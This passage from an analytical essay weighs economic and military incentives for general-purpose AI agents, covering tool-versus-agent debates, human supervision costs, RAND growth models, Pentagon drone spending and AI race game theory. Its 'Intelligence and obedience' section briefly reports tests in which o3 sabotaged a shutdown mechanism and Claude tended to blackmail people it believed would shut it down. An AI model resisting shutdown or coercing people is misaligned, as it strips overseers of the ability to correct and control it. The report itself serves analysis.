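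Carlsmith shows how separate services could do even a chief executive's long-term planning. One system proposes plans, and another predicts how each would affect the company's earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into jobs for further systems. None of the four runs the company, but together they plan and act much as an agent would. The company could also leave some steps, such as the legal check, to people. Drexler's picture is therefore a real alternative to one all-purpose machine. It is less clearly an alternative to general-purpose AI, because a buyer could still give the collection almost any task.

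*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a generalist would drive out specialists in a simulated market. At each step of a task, the agents whose instructions fit the situation bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and receives any reward that its action earns. An agent can therefore make money by taking steps that help later agents, even if it never finishes a task itself. Every agent also pays regular rent. The program deletes agents that go bankrupt and creates modified copies of the rich ones.

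In one experiment, the agents answered financial questions using four tools, and each specialist could use only one. After 30 training tasks, the specialists together answered 60% of the test questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools. Qi and colleagues also put a generalist with every tool into the market. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to a single agent. Two groups of specialists, which searched company filings and the web, grew to between five and eight agents. Qi and colleagues found that the generalist's instructions had become broad and diluted, while the specialists had developed sharper rules.

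Although this is good evidence that dividing up work can help, it is poor evidence that narrow AI is enough, because all the agents ran on the same general-purpose language model and differed only in their instructions and tools. Nobody had to pay *F* for a specialist, and the model's seller would earn money from specialist and generalist agents alike.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

A general system can be useful without acting on its own. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a tool. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ask for another or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, both tools and agents first calculate which action would do best by some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries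 out the action.

Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from action in AGI, as they usually can in other software, and that people should expect AGI to work this way by default. He saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its users, since it would have no goal that tricking them could serve. He described a tool-like AGI as potentially "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

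The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two replies. The first is that agents are better at acting, and customers ultimately want action. People use Google Maps because they want to arrive somewhere, and many would rather not drive at all. The second is that agents are better at learning, so a tool would be less intelligent as well as less convenient.

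Branwen supports the first reply with the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer suggest moves and chose among them. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Once a person introduces more errors than they correct, an employer would be paying them to make the work worse. However, that point is easier to recognize in chess, which has exact rules and a clear winner, than in a field such as personnel management.

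### How much a supervisor slows things down

A person who has to approve each action also costs time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much. Let *h* be the share of the time that the person takes, and suppose the machine's part becomes *k* times faster. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{k}}$$

If the person's work accounts for half of the original time, the overall speedup *S* can never exceed two, however fast the machine becomes. A bank might take ten minutes to process a loan application, five for the software's analysis and five for an employee's review. Software that is ten times faster would reduce the total to 5.5 minutes, and infinitely fast software would reduce it to five. With the software that is ten times faster and no review, an application would take half a minute, a twentieth of the original time.

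The better the software gets, the more the bank gains by removing the employee. Branwen applies the law to high-frequency trading, where firms compete to buy and sell within fractions of a second and waiting for a human decision would ruin the business. Few businesses need that speed. A customer who expects an answer tomorrow won't mind waiting five minutes for it, and a bank with more applications can hire more reviewers, though it has to pay them.

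The bank could also have its employee review only one application in ten. Each application would then take one minute on average, ten times faster than at the start. This is half the speed-up of full automation, and it keeps some human supervision. Amdahl's law is a good argument for less supervision, but it doesn't show that the best amount is zero.

Li and colleagues give a different reason for keeping people involved. They find that the cost of a vision system rises steeply as it approaches perfect accuracy. In their calculations for a simple choice between two answers, such as whether a part works, a small model replaced 80% of the human labour. Raising this to 91% took four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times the size. A firm may therefore do better to buy the cheaper system and leave the doubtful cases to its staff.

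Some researchers argue that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run, and not merely a stage on the way to full automation. But they also find that when many firms share the cost of one system, improving it is worth the expense, and people keep only a small part of the task.

### Does an agent learn better?

Branwen argues that an AI system might learn faster if it could choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem or which experiment to run next, because some information is more valuable than other information. Similarly, doctors who check their results during a clinical trial, and can stop once the answer is clear, may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Branwen also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act like a tool by only giving advice.

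The logical argument is sound, but it compares the best possible systems, and buyers must choose among existing ones. It also assumes, as Branwen acknowledges, that the agent has learned when not to act. An accounts department might reasonably choose a tool that can't send payments rather than an agent that rarely sends a wrong one.

The kinds of action that help with learning are also fairly limited. A system that decides which web pages to read before it answers a question is making choices, but its user still decides what to do with the answer. Karnofsky could accept this sort of agency and still keep the system from spending money or sending emails. Branwen would reply that no sharp line separates the two kinds of action. Even Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts, because thousands of drivers follow its directions, though each driver can still ignore them. The argument about learning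 is therefore a good case for letting AI search and experiment, but a weaker one for letting it act without approval.

### Carlsmith's reasons to expect agents

Carlsmith sees pressure towards AI agents because they are useful, because the available techniques may favour them and because systems may become agents by accident, but he has doubts about how strong this pressure is.

Carlsmith argues that planning is useful because many tasks require choosing actions by predicting their results. A company can't try a thousand product launches to see which works. Even a system that only answers questions might need to plan what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the programs that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though people might have expected those tasks to require high-level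 plans. Specialisation may also reduce the need for planning, since a worker with one job on a production line can do it without understanding the business.

The argument about techniques is that if most useful tasks come with little training data, a system that already understands the world and can plan may be the easiest to adapt to them. Training on internet text already teaches models a lot about the world, whether or not a particular task requires it. But Carlsmith observed that the AI systems of the time mostly did not plan with a broad understanding of the world, which might have been a clue to what would be valuable later.

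That clue is much weaker evidence now. Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe the industry's turn towards agents in *An Economy of AI Agents*. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and in May it released Codex, which does programming work in many steps. Companies can misjudge demand, but they would hardly have moved in this direction together if they thought customers wanted only advice.

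Agents might arise by accident. A system trained only to predict text might learn to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and separate programs might behave like an agent once someone connects them. Carlsmith notes that builders could respond to the dangers of agents by choosing other designs, and that some might avoid agents because such systems could deserve moral concern. He doubts that all builders would be equally careful. He says he would be substantially reassured to learn that agents have no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

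### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, tried to put a number on that advantage for a whole economy. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, modelled two imaginary futures. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers find new ideas but never works by itself. In Agent World, AI agents do research of their own and also produce goods and services alongside people. Output *Y* in the two worlds is

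$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}(AL)^{1-\alpha} \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\left[A(L+\omega N)\right]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *K* is physical capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents, and *ω* is the number of workers that one agent can replace. The exponent *α*, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital.

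Computing hardware determines how many agents there are, and its price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents also become able to help make more agents, so their number can grow faster than the stock of hardware. In both worlds, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. The only response available in Tool World is to put more people into research, while researchers in Agent World can also add machines.

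Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6 points. Sytsma gives inconsistent figures for the size of Agent World's economy in 2045 relative to Tool World's: "nearly four times" as large, "three times" as large, 3.6 times as large and, in his table of results, 3.55 times as large.

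All of these figures overstate the typical result. Twenty years of growth at the two mean rates would leave Agent World's economy only about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's, and at the median rates about 1.7 times. The average ratio is higher because growth exploded in a few runs, some of which ended with an economy several orders of magnitude larger. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by a tenth of a percentage point on average. This happened when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

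The model's assumptions guarantee much of the result. Sytsma sets *N* to zero in Tool World and never lets *ω* fall below one, so even the worst agent in any run can fully replace a human worker. With the same capital, technology and workforce, adding such agents can only raise output. He calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising" because the model ties Tool World to the size of the human population.

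The model also understates the value of tools, because it assumes that they speed up research but never directly help anyone to produce goods or services. In the experiments that Acemoglu used, customer-support software helped people work faster. In Tool World, that software would raise output only through new ideas. Including the direct gains would make the gap smaller.

The size of the gap is a result of the model rather than an assumption, but it depends heavily on guesses. The most important guess is how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, and Sytsma tries values that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The share of output that goes into computing hardware, which varies from 0.3% to 10%, also matters a great deal. The model is therefore useful for showing how valuable agents might be if they could fully replace people. It cannot show that they will be able to, or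 that an ordinary firm would gain more from an agent than from a good tool.

Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, and that displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs. He calculates that the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how much society dislikes risk, to make up for the lost growth until 2045. He considers this a fairly modest requirement if the alternative includes a chance of catastrophe. But no buyer has to choose between the two worlds. A firm considering an agent compares its price with the wages it would save, and gives little weight to the risk to everyone else.

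### Intelligence and obedience

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In a 1960 passage quoted by Branwen, he wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argued that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have controlled their less intelligent masters.

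Unlike a slave, a machine may have no interests of its own, but the conflict does not depend entirely on such interests, because a servant also has to interpret orders. Hadfield and Koh repeat the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The owner can't specify which products to sell, what to promise customers or which legal risks to take. If the agent asked about each of these, it would save the owner little work, but if it decides for itself, the owner has to accept thousands of choices without seeing them. Buyers pay for this discretion, which also makes it hard to check whether the agent has obeyed.

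Buyers want obedient systems, which gives sellers a reason to provide them. As Carlsmith points out, a system that doesn't behave as its designers intend is often less useful. A company whose coding agent deleted customers' databases would quickly lose business. The market probably works fairly well against failures like this, which are frequent, visible and expensive to the buyer. Sellers can also charge more for an agent that needs less checking, which gives them a reason to invest in reliability.

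Market pressure works less well when buyers can't see a system's flaws. Hadfield and Koh compare training a model to writing an employment contract. An employer can never list everything an employee should and shouldn't do, and a developer's training targets are incomplete in the same way, so the developer can't be sure what goals the resulting system has. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested hiring an assassin to solve marital trouble. In other tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Few customers would think of running such tests, so a model with these tendencies might sell as well as one without them.

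Sellers also have too little reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. In the wage-bill example, an employer saves $32,000 a year by using a machine instead of a $40,000 bookkeeper. Suppose the machine has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that costs the employer $1 million. The employer's expected loss is $1,000 a year, so it should still buy the machine. If the failure also cost other people $100 million, their expected loss would be $100,000 a year, about three times what the employer saves. The employer would pay little for a safer machine unless the employer were legally liable for the damage.

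Obedience to the buyer would not solve this problem either. A fraudster wants an obedient agent as much as an honest shopkeeper does, and the victims have no say in the purchase. Buyers' demand therefore gives firms a good reason to make systems that follow customers' instructions in ordinary use, but a much weaker reason to prevent failures that are rare or hidden, or that mainly hurt other people.

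## Machines as soldiers and what states gain from them

Armed forces, like firms, buy machines to do people's work. A firm compares the price of a machine with a wage, but an army also has to consider what an enemy could do with the same machine. Some of the benefits an army wants, such as fewer dead soldiers, have no market price. Its reasons for buying machines call for different degrees of general intelligence, and narrow systems would satisfy several of them.

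### Speed and numbers

An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 15 kilometres away will hit the ship 50 seconds later. A crew that needed a minute to confer would be too late. Since 1980, US Navy ships have therefore carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Phalanx does only this job, which does not require a more general system.

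GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan* quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that AI was making sensing 10, 100 or 1,000 times as fast. But by Amdahl's law, even faster sensing saves little more time once a battle commander's decisions take up most of what remains. The commander weighs law, politics, supplies and guesses about the enemy, so a machine that took over those decisions would need something much closer to general intelligence.

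Machines also let a state field a large force with far fewer people. Suppose an army wants 100,000 drones in the air at once. With one pilot for each, it needs 100,000 pilots on every shift, but if software does the flying and one person supervises 50 drones, it needs only 2,000 supervisors. Cheap drones also strain the defender's budget. If a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $4 million, the defender spends 80 times as much as the attacker. The drones' software has to navigate, keep formation and recognise targets, and narrow systems can do all of these.

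However, drones cannot replace infantry in an occupied town. A soldier at a checkpoint may have to search a car, calm a frightened family and notice that a driver's story makes no sense, all within an hour. A machine that did this would need general intelligence and a more capable body than current robots have, since they still have trouble clearing a table.

### Casualties and broken radio links

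An army can save lives with very little machine intelligence. In 1972 the British Army began using a small tracked robot called Wheelbarrow to deal with bombs in Northern Ireland, while an operator steered it by remote control from a safe distance. Autonomy helps only when operators are scarce or the link to them fails.

A government that loses only machines doesn't have to justify soldiers' deaths to its public, which makes it easier to use force. But relying on machines can also make a threat less convincing. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026, a speaker praised plans for a "largely unmanned tripwire" on Europe's eastern flank. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why tripwires made up of soldiers had worked. The small Western garrison in Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed its soldiers,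 and their governments could hardly have stayed out of the war. Losing robots would put much less pressure on a government to fight.

Remote control fails when an enemy jams the radio. Both sides in Ukraine have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI, and with software that keeps a drone on its target for the last stretch after the link is lost. General judgement would be valuable on longer missions, where designers can't list every case in advance. An unmanned submarine out of contact for a month might meet a fishing fleet, a damaged neutral ship or a crew trying to surrender. But a large general model needs more computing hardware and electricity than a small drone can carry, and jamming cuts the drone off from any data centre that could run the model for it. The loss of communications therefore favours small, narrow models for most of the drones that armies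 are now buying in bulk.

### Cyber and intelligence work

The best military reasons to want general systems come from cyber and intelligence work. The general-purpose AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux could presumably also find flaws in an enemy's networks. An attacker also has to read unfamiliar documentation, guess how an organisation runs its computers and change the plan when something fails.

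Intelligence analysts work with intercepted calls in many languages, satellite pictures, shipping records and rumours. Narrow systems can handle parts of this work. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which trained software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. But a system that only recognises people and vehicles is of limited help to an analyst who wants to know whether a neighbouring state is preparing to invade, because the analyst has to combine all the sources and allow for deception.

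Armed forces, like other buyers, may pay for general systems when narrow ones would do. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Such purchases support general capabilities even when the task is narrow. So far they have given sellers only a modest incentive. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, while Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

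### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build intelligent military machines in the 1980s. Its Strategic Computing programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA chose one application for each of three services:

- The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could find its own way across country, for instance to scout.
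- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", software that helped a fighter pilot to follow events and choose what to do.
- The Navy would get a battle-management system to help commanders understand a situation at sea and plan their response.

A Japanese project helped prompt the programme. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse with their users. American computer scientists warned that Japan might take over the computer industry, and DARPA used the warning when it asked Congress for money.

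The military applications were also partly a selling point. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, mainly wanted to advance computing as a whole, from chips to software that could see and reason. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would more readily fund machines with an obvious military use. A programme's stated justification can therefore exaggerate its military motive as well as hide it.

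The land vehicle followed about a kilometre of road in 1985, at roughly three kilometres an hour. It later went faster, but shadows and changing light caused errors in its vision software, and the Army never received a working scout vehicle. The pilot's associate worked in simulators but never entered service. The naval programs got furthest, and the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor used some of them.

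DARPA had expected better chips, new computer designs and smarter software to arrive on schedule and fit together, so a delay in one held up the others. Much of the software relied on expert systems, which worked in situations that the experts had foreseen and often failed elsewhere. After 1987 new managers cut the funding for AI and shifted the programme towards faster computers. Japan's project ended at about the same time, after spending around $400 million, without producing the machines it had promised. Military money and fear of a foreign rival had kept researchers employed for a decade, but the projects needed ideas that nobody had yet.

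DARPA did better with a narrower program. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the US military used DART, a planning tool DARPA had supported, to schedule the transport of people and supplies. DARPA later stated that DART alone had repaid its thirty years of spending on AI. That claim may be generous, but the military already understood logistics, and the task had clear constraints and visible savings.

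### American plans and money in 2026

In October 2026 Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous and robotic systems, about 50 times the cost of Strategic Computing before adjusting for inflation. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that he called it a one-time investment and expected the Pentagon to handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones that year and millions later.

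The request came on top of $53.6 billion sought in the 2027 budget for an initiative called Drone Dominance. The largest shares are $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. Only $4.5 billion, about 8%, is for "collaborative autonomy", which broadly means getting machines to work together. The Pentagon wants large numbers of machines, but little of this money would reward work on making them generally intelligent.

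Hegseth wanted the $50 billion to come through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. The money would be part of a $350 billion defence package. Trump renewed his call for the package in November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes the full request as a long shot. After the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, McDougall wrote in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026) that a reconciliation bill was probably off the table. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

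Some of the money may arrive anyway. The Senate bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget, and *Defense, 2027*, from the Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, lists drones and defences against them among its priorities. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technologist, also said the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg (2026) reported in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. Actually cutting those weapons would be better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than any request for extra money. But Michael was still trying to persuade Congress when he said this, and threatening to cut other programmes is a common bargaining tactic.

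Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by October. A new command of this type needs legislation, but the memo suggests that the secretary could delegate his existing powers if none passes. Officials want the command to provide cheap unmanned weapons and to win "the cost exchange", the contest over what each side spends to destroy the other's equipment.

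On 2 June Trump signed an executive order to speed up the adoption of AI and strengthen cyber defence across the government. Three days later he issued NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that aimed for "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It directed agencies to buy advanced models faster, plan for more computing power and update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

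Neither directive came with its own funding, as Lackey (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. The Pentagon buys most software for its commands from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained them. An emergency request for $87.6 billion contained no dedicated funding for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from the spending he recommends. His account is still useful evidence that the White House's ambitions for AI exceeded the funding it had arranged.

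### Chinese plans

China's leaders have announced similar aims. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for AI to support military command, simulation and equipment, and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. The 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

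These documents discuss the same topics as the American ones, including faster command, unmanned forces and military use of civilian technology. But they contain no figure comparable to Hegseth's $50 billion, and China's published defence budget has no separate line for autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell which country is spending more. The documents are also weaker evidence about AGI than about drones, since a state can automate its army without trying to match the human mind.

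### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Pentagon relies on private companies for its most capable models, and a company may not want its model to do everything the Pentagon wants. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, the company decided not to renew its contract. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over a similar disagreement.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On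 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision under two laws, with different results. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued from three earlier cases that it would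 probably agree to.

The government's argument is about reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. An air force would have the same worry about a manufacturer that could ground its jets during a war. Trump made this a general rule in NSPM-11, ordering agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which the armed forces depend. The court decided only whether the department had adequate grounds to see a risk, not whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

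The limits are also harder to apply than they sound. Since 2012 the Pentagon has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Taken literally, this definition covers Phalanx, which few people want to ban. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what the term means. The government would settle doubtful cases under an "any lawful use" clause, while Anthropic's terms would give the company a say. The White House memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC dismissed its promises on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

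Anthropic's refusal is some evidence that more than revenue guides its decisions, since it knowingly put government business at risk. But the original contract was small compared with its other sales, and Anthropic might have lost staff or customers who cared about the limits if it had given way. The Pentagon's decision is clearer evidence of its priorities, since it chose to give up one of the best available models rather than accept a supplier's restrictions on how to use it.

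### Could AGI give one state a decisive advantage?

Some strategists expect AGI to give an army much more than the gradual improvements that drones and better military intelligence would bring. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, calls AGI "the ultimate asymmetric weapon". Zweibelson uses "AGI" to mean what others call superintelligence. Borrowing from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, he compares today's AI to the atomic bomb and AGI to the far more destructive hydrogen bomb.

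Zweibelson argues that if an AI system could write one good doctoral dissertation in a month, its owner could run 1,000 copies and get 1,000 dissertations, some of them about how to improve the AI so that it worked faster still. The first state to build AGI might make decades of progress in weapons within a few years, and states without it would have no defence. In the future he imagines, however, the American and Chinese systems attack each other in 2030 and destroy nearly all advanced technology within hours.

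Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND give a more cautious version in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). One of the five problems is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Their example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws that its owner could launch a cyberattack that left the enemy unable to strike back in kind. But they observe that new technology has rarely produced such weapons, nuclear arms being an exception, and that how well institutions adopt a technology usually matters more than who invents it.

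Adoption can be put into a simple sum. Suppose one state builds AGI *L* months before its rival. It then needs *A*₁ months to turn AGI into forces it can use, and the rival needs *A*₂ months after building its own. The first state has the only such forces for a period of

$$W = L + A_2 - A_1$$

If *L* is 6 months and both states need 24 months, *W* is 6 months. If the leader needs 30 months and the rival still needs 24, *W* is zero and the lead gives no military advantage. The United States has reason to worry about *A*₁. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the slow purchase of innovative technology and the incomplete use of lessons from recent wars. It also criticises the Pentagon for having committed only half of an earlier one-time package almost a year after Congress passed it.

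A believer in decisive advantage could reply that AGI would also shorten adoption by writing the software, planning the factories and training the staff. It might also do so much research in six months that the leader's forces would be a generation ahead. This argument is reasonable for software but weaker for missiles and drones, which need explosives, motors, chips and factories however good their designs are. The same Senate committee lists "persistent constraints" on defence production among the country's weaknesses.

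Enemies would also respond. They could jam drones, disperse their forces, disconnect important networks or sabotage the leader's data centres. They might use weaker AI to find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone exploited them. Nuclear weapons make the leader's task even harder. If the enemy had ten missile submarines at sea and AGI gave the leader a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others, the chance of sinking all ten would be 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. A 40% chance that at least one submarine survives to destroy several cities would deter most governments. If the same discovery exposed all the submarines at once, the chances would no longer be independent and the leader's position would be much stronger.

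A cyberattack is therefore the most plausible route to a sudden advantage, since the leader could copy the weapon at once without building anything. Even then, the attacker would have to trust the weapon to work the first time, on systems nobody could fully test in advance. The broader claim that AGI would let one state dominate all others depends on several further steps, any of which could fail. But a government that puts the chance of them all succeeding at 5% still has a strong incentive to keep up if it thinks a rival with such an advantage could dictate terms to it for decades.

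### Soldiers who do not refuse orders

Machine soldiers would not desert, tire or panic, and they might carry out orders that people would refuse. Such obedience can matter more to a ruler's safety at home than to an army's success abroad. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. But when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors removed him and other soldiers carried out the order. Even so, a ruler who needs thousands of people to use force has to worry about how many will agree.

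In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho extends this argument to the whole of politics. He argues that elites have always depended on large numbers of other people for work and military strength. With capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's power would no longer depend on its population. Its elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. To show how quickly a weapon can change who matters, he gives the example of the samurai, who were probably the most skilled swordsmen in the world but were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Their place in Japanese society soon disappeared.

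Rights do not depend only on a ruler's need for soldiers. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has remained a democracy. Its government still needs people to work and pay taxes, so the example does not show what would happen if machines did that work too. But it suggests that an end to mass armies would not by itself end democracy. Courts, elections and habits of compromise can also outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while.

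A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who maintain the machines, update their software and hold the codes that command them. Instead of a mutiny by thousands of soldiers, the ruler might fear one by a dozen engineers, who could find it easier to conspire. Dividing control among several groups would reduce that danger but give each group some power to refuse orders.

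How intelligent the machines must be depends on the order. A narrow drone can fire at anyone in a public square and, like a landmine, has no ability to refuse. To govern a hostile population, a ruler would also need fairly general machines that could find opponents, question them, guard prisoners and run offices. General systems may also refuse orders, because their developers can train them to reject some requests. Whoever controls the training then has some of the influence that soldiers used to have.

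It is hard to know how many governments act on this incentive, since no ruler would announce it. A government could buy the same armed robots to protect its soldiers from an invader or to protect its ruler from the public. NSPM-11 is similarly ambiguous. Trump justifies it by the need for an unbroken chain of command from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the troops. Machines that reliably follow that chain could make the armed forces more accountable if courts and elections constrain the person at the top. Without those constraints, the machines would replace soldiers who are among the last people able to refuse that person's orders.

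## Racing to build it before a rival does

A government or company may build general-purpose AI because it expects a rival to build it otherwise, even if it would prefer that nobody built it. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes a version of this reasoning that he often hears, which is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't.

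Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build, because a 10% chance of ruin is better than a 20% chance. Yet both countries would be safer if neither built it.

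Each side's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to build. If the Americans put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, they would do better to hold back. Such estimates can also be self-fulfilling, since Chinese officials who see the Americans building have more reason to build too.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, offers two ways to describe this situation. In the tables below, countries A and B each decide whether to build superintelligence. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does best by building alone:

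| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A builds | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, a country does best if both hold back:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference is the payoff from building alone, which is 12 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should build whatever it expects B to do, since 12 beats 10 and 1 beats 0. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when they could both have had 10. In the stag hunt, A should build only if it expects B to. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, though any of them may run off after a hare. Katzke and Futerman, who supplied the stag-hunt numbers, call this game a trust dilemma. (They print the unequal pairs in the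 opposite order, so their table works only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

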